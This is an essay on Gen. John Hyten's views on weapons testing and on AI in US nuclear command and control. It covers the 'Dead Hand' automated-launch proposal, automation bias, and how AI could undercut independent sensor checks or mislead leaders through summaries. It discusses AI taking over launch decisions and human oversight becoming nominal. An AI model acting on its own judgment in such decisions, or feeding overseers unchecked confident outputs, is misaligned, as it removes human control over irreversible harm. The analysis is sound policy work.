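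He contrasted this with the 1960s, when the country built 800 land-based nuclear missiles and their silos in five years. Work on replacing the missiles began around 2015, and the new ones would not be fully in service until about 2035, even if everything went well.

Hyten blamed fear of failure. In 2000 the Pentagon had concluded that it no longer had a rival its own size, so it could remove risk from development and test only when it expected success. After an American hypersonic vehicle failed its first test, officials investigated for two years, then cancelled the programme when the second test failed. Hyten said the United States had carried out nine hypersonic tests in about five years, while China had carried out "hundreds".

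The comparison covers tests, not working weapons, and Hyten said the exact Chinese figure was classified. It is better evidence of how differently the two countries develop weapons than of how far ahead either one is.

Hyten's model was Discoverer, the cover name for the first American spy satellite programme. A painting of Discoverer 14 taking off hung in the Pentagon, and he liked it because the first 13 had failed in about 18 months. His count was slightly off, since Discoverer 13 did return its capsule, though without film. Engineers fitted each one with instruments, found out what had gone wrong, and launched another. Hyten said that the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un had also let his missile engineers learn from failure, whereas Kim's father and grandfather had killed those who failed.

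Hyten was not entirely consistent about how to treat people who failed. He told reporters that failure was part of learning, but a few weeks earlier at Brookings he had said that in an earlier, faster era, people who failed "were fired, and we found somebody else".

The best objection to his argument comes from the history of weapons that reached soldiers before they worked. According to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, Congress created an independent test office in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed embarrassingly in tests. Soldiers who had no say in the risk can die when a rifle jams in a firefight, whereas a satellite that never returns its film costs money.

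Engineers also learn nothing from failing fast if they don't notice the failure. Everyone knew when a Discoverer capsule was missing, but targeting software can misidentify a building and still appear to work. Somebody has to check its answers against the truth under realistic conditions, preferably somebody who doesn't depend on the programme's success.

The Pentagon has recently cut its weapons-testing staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the test office had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Office staff told GAO (2026) that the services might use a fast-track acquisition route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding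 weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

Hyten's argument does not justify these cuts. He wanted more tests, with more instruments, and the Discoverer engineers improved because they studied every failure. He complained about two-year investigations and programmes that stopped after one failure. It should be possible to fix both problems without losing independent checks. GAO has recommended involving testers when a programme is first planned and testing repeatedly as the design changes.

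Hyten accepted failure in development but not in nuclear operations. Missile engineers can easily meet both standards, because they can let unarmed prototypes fail in tests before any crew receives the finished weapon. This is harder with software. The companies Hyten admired release new code every day, so their products never really leave development, and each update can introduce a new mistake.

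## Whether a human in the loop is enough

In August 2019, while Hyten was still running STRATCOM, deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin (2019) proposed giving a machine the decision he wanted to keep for people. They argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the American command system came from an era when missiles would have been launched from deep inside Soviet territory, leaving a president time to react. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and military AI were cutting that time, they wrote, and the old system might now be too slow for a president to think properly and still get an order out.

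### Is there time for a person to decide?

They preferred an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that would detect an attack, choose the response and direct the forces. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) lists the alternatives they offered. The United States could make its forces better able to retaliate after a strike, prepare to strike first when an enemy seemed about to attack, or put nuclear weapons near its rivals' borders to push them into arms control talks.

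The Soviet Union built Perimeter, nicknamed "Dead Hand," in case an attack killed the country's leaders. If the system lost contact with the military command and detected signs of a nuclear explosion, three officers in a deep bunker were to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and set off the remaining missiles. Lowther and McGiffin's system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat, without waiting for an explosion. That would make it faster than Perimeter but much easier to fool, since false warnings of an attack are far more common than false detections of a nuclear explosion.

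The proposal is less outlandish than it sounds, because presidents already choose from options that planners wrote and lawyers checked long before. Kehler told senators that commanders under attack would be following a playbook. Under Lowther and McGiffin's system, people would still write the responses in advance, but the machine would take over deciding whether an attack is really under way and whether it is the kind the plan was written for. But that was the first question Hyten asked whenever an alert came in, and the one he most wanted people to answer.

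Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field that the United States did not need to hurry. A country with second-strike forces that would survive a nuclear attack "can probably absorb some of these variations in speed" because it can always retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin point out that a second strike means somebody has already suffered a first one. That's true, but an automatic launch wouldn't stop the incoming missiles either. It would save the land-based missiles from destruction in their silos, and it might deter the attack. The case for it therefore depends on an enemy who knows the submarines will survive but attacks anyway, hoping the president will be slow, and such an enemy seems unlikely.

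Horowitz's reply is weaker if the submarines are no longer safe. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, warns that an adversary might combine AI with advanced sensors to find them, and might then be tempted to try a disarming first strike (Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*). Horowitz accepts that a lot depends on the submarines' safety, and argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that states are less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways when they trust their second-strike forces.

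Even then, there are other ways to gain time. Lin notes that a country without silo-based missiles would have no need to launch them on warning, though he takes no position on whether the United States should scrap its own. The United States also already has a safeguard in case an attack kills its leadership. *On the Precipice*, a paper by Hays (2026) for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the country's fallback command centres, including one aboard E-4B aircraft.

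Horowitz says developers would also have to train an early-warning algorithm entirely on simulated data, because no country has fired nuclear missiles at another. They would learn whether the simulations were accurate only when a real attack or a convincing false alarm occurred. An article in War on the Rocks cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value within minutes. A mistaken nuclear launch, unlike a fall in share prices, could not be reversed.

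Hyten's position holds up well here. A president who can retaliate tomorrow doesn't need a machine to retaliate in the next five minutes.

### Does a person still decide if AI supplies the picture?

A president could keep the final decision and still have very little control over it. Lin imagines a command chain with no people between the sensors and the national leader. Software would process all the satellite and radar data and produce a recommendation, stated with great confidence. This technically counts as a human in the loop because the leader makes the decision, but the leader would know only what the software reported about the attack.

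People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Field describes an experiment in which pilots said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence, but trusted it anyway in the simulator. They then told the experimenters there had been other evidence, when there had been none.

Field doesn't give the number of pilots or how often they made this mistake, and they weren't working in a missile warning centre, where crews have set procedures for checking a second sensor. So the experiment can't show how often a STRATCOM officer would make the same mistake. The invented evidence is still worrying, because Hyten's safeguard depends on somebody looking for a second sign of attack, and these pilots reported one that did not exist.

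In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with a person's approval, killing all 290 people on board. Hays uses the case to warn that faster automated systems can leave people too little time to deliberate, and he says nominal human oversight often fails under time pressure and overload.

An invented example shows how much the second check matters. Suppose a sensor examines 100 million events, such as flashes of heat, and 100 of them are real attacks. The sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm once in every 10,000 harmless events. It will raise 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Any given alarm therefore has only about a 1% chance of being a real attack, even though the sensor is right about almost every event.

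A second sensor that is just as good, and whose errors are independent of the first's, would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks but only about one of the 10,000 false alarms, so two alarms together would mean about a 99% chance of attack. If the second sensor repeated all of the first one's errors, the chance would stay at 1%. If it repeated even one in a hundred of the first one's false alarms, the chance would drop to about 50%.

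This is the mathematical case for requiring two kinds of sensor, as the military does. AI could undermine that rule without anybody deciding to drop it. If one model processes both the infrared and the radar data, a flaw in the model can corrupt both, and the officer will see two confirmations that are not independent.

Something similar happened in November 1979, when somebody accidentally loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. A realistic tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so somebody had to look beyond that data to catch the error. Lin thinks an AI that judged only the sensor data would almost certainly have reported an attack.

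The case for using AI in early warning is still good. Depp and Scharre (2024) argue that it could reduce nuclear risk by improving warning, as long as its designers avoid automation bias. Hays reports that developers are exploring the use of AI to tell real threats from space debris and solar reflections. Reflected sunlight caused the false alarm that Petrov had to judge in 1983, so better software might have spared him the decision.

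But adding a second, independent sensor helps more than making one sensor more accurate. If AI made the hypothetical sensor a hundred times less prone to false alarms, a single alarm would still mean only about a 50% chance of attack. If two ordinary sensors with independent errors both raised an alarm, an attack would be much more likely. AI is probably safest in missile warning as an additional check that can raise doubts about an alarm, with the original sensors and their crews left in place.

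In 2019, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told an intelligence conference that nobody was a stronger proponent of military AI than he was, but he made an exception for nuclear command and control. When asked for his view of Lowther and McGiffin's article, he answered, "No. We do not," according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*.

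Shanahan objected partly because the technology was immature and needed a lot of testing. That is a weaker objection than Hyten's, because testing might eventually remove it. Hyten had told the Harvard students that a machine should not start a nuclear war even with full AI capabilities.

By 2025 Shanahan thought that banning automated launch was the relatively easy part. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive, even if the AI is outside the nuclear system. For example, an image-recognition model might misidentify a vehicle, an analyst might use a language model to summarise the reports, and the summary might end up in a briefing on nuclear options. The president might never learn that AI was involved.

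Suppose, in the invented example, that intelligence reports persuade the warning crews that war is close, so they expect one event in a thousand to be a real attack instead of one in a million. The same alarm from the same sensor would then mean about a 91% chance of attack. A mistaken summary written days earlier, by a tool nobody thinks of as nuclear, could therefore make a false alarm look almost certainly real.

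Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and the military to map how AI in other systems could affect nuclear decisions. He also thought language models were too brittle for this kind of analysis. Language models have improved much since September 2025, but that doesn't resolve his main worry, because people check a tool less as it becomes more reliable.

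He was probably too generous about official intentions when he wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. STRATCOM had already announced that it was developing AI tools to support leaders' decisions, and it told Congress in March 2025 that it saw a way to bring machine learning into the nuclear architecture.

Lin is more willing to say where AI could be useful. He considers a use less risky if mistakes would do little harm, businesses already do something similar, and people have time to review the output and can compare it with a known right answer. It also helps if the rest of the system can work without the AI and if somebody can limit the damage when it fails. Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets most of these conditions. Planning a cruise missile's route in peacetime at least leaves time for review.

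Missile warning is a poor setting for relying on a human in the loop. A mistake could kill millions, crews have minutes to assess a warning, and they may not learn whether it was real until the missiles land or fail to arrive.

Lin also thinks AI could strengthen human control. The Pentagon continuously screens people who work with nuclear weapons for problems such as debt, drug misuse and security violations. AI could flag cases for a human to review, or help confirm people's identities at the door by how they walk.

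Lin's tests are a sensible way to judge one use of AI at a time. Shanahan objects that several harmless-looking uses can combine, with errors from each carrying into the next. An image model for conventional targeting could pass most of Lin's tests and still contribute to a false nuclear warning. The tests would work better if planners applied them to the whole route information takes to the president.

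### Can nuclear command stay separate from conventional networks?

Hyten wanted conventional forces to share data as widely as possible and nuclear command to keep people at its critical points. Doing both is easiest if the two systems are separate, but they are becoming less so. Hays argues that NC3 modernisation must align with CJADC2, the successor to Hyten's JADC2. CJADC2 is meant for conventional operations, but Hays considers its core tools, including automated threat detection and real-time information sharing, directly relevant to nuclear forces.

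The best argument for connecting them is that a president can't judge a nuclear warning without knowing what is happening in the conventional war. The other side's next move means something different if American forces have just bombed a missile base. General Anthony Cotton, who led STRATCOM from 2022 to 2025, told an intelligence conference in October 2024 that no command would fight alone in a future conflict and that leaders might otherwise receive contradictory data. He also said in that speech, *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, that better technology would allow closer integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities.

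But the two systems have different purposes. CJADC2 is meant to let American forces act faster than an enemy can decide. Breaking Defense reported in 2019 that the Pentagon's standard term for its use of AI had become "human *on* the loop", partly because a person would be too slow in fields such as cyber defence. Nuclear command is meant to prevent any launch the president has not ordered, and some of its parts are deliberately slow. Hays says designers meant the electronic locks on nuclear weapons to add friction and give people a last chance to intervene.

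Hays wants nuclear safety to take priority and resilience to come before speed, but he does not fully explain how to protect these priorities while bringing in tools from a network built for speed. His own list of risks shows how hard that could be. Software that reroutes messages around damaged links might accidentally drop an important decision-maker from the conference call, leaving that person unable to object. Yet something would have to choose among the nearly infinite number of pathways Hyten had asked for to carry nuclear messages, and AI could do this faster than people in a cyberattack.

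Keeping AI separate from the nuclear command system would not solve the problem by itself. Lin thinks a nuclear war is much more likely to grow out of a conventional one than to start with a surprise attack. He imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the enemy also used those satellites for its nuclear forces, the enemy might think a nuclear strike was coming. This could happen even if the nuclear command system used no AI and everyone in it did their job properly.

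This is the weakest part of Hyten's position, because even if a person had to approve a nuclear launch, a conventional force moving at machine speed could still create the crisis in which that person had to decide. The problem is more pressing given what Scharre and Depp say in the 2026 interview *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They say nuclear AI is a low priority at the Pentagon, apart from work such as cyber security for NC3, while planning and intelligence analysis are getting most of the attention. The Pentagon has already used AI for both in operations in Iran.

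At a minimum, nuclear warning needs some sensors and communications that don't depend on the shared network or its software. Conventional data could still reach the president if the people presenting it knew where it came from.

### What became of the position in policy

Hyten's successors have said much the same. In his 2024 speech, Cotton said that AI would improve decisions but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us." He also called for research into the indirect use of AI in nuclear decisions, almost a year before Shanahan's article.

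Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Cotton as wanting a human decision in the loop "to maximize the adoption of these capabilities", which makes human involvement sound like a way to promote the software. In STRATCOM's transcript, the sentence ends after "loop", and the phrase about adoption begins the next sentence, which explains why the command needed better data.

Cotton did not mention Hyten in the speech. The magazine names Hyten as one of the predecessors who had dealt with NC3 modernisation, but doesn't credit him with any influence on Cotton's policy. Two commanders with the same job could easily have reached the same view separately.

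Congress took a similar position in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. According to Hays, the act includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's order requires positive human actions.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this position when they met in Lima in November 2024. In the Chinese account that Lin quotes, they stressed the need for human control, "instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step, but it is a small one. The agreement covers only the decision itself, is not binding, and does not include Russia, the only country whose attack Hyten thought would leave a president just minutes.

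Governments have found it hard to go further. Shanahan notes that a draft American declaration on military AI promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons. Lin doubts that countries could verify a stricter agreement. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but inspectors would have to see the code a computer is running to tell what it is doing, and a government could disguise the code's purpose. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must nevertheless turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

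Admiral Richard Correll took over STRATCOM in December 2025. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he said at a conference in August 2026 that the military should develop AI in a way that "preserves human judgment" and that AI would not replace people for key decisions. But he said the first country to harness AI fully and responsibly, including for command and control, would have a "possibly existential advantage." Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) quotes his warning that adversaries could use AI in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks."

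Correll's two aims conflict, because a commander who fears losing the race has a reason to give people less time. GovCIO Media's account does not specify which decisions he considers key. He wants AI to flag signs of change long before human analysts can, which would give leaders earlier warning. It would also let AI influence whether leaders expect an attack, and therefore how seriously they take the next alarm.
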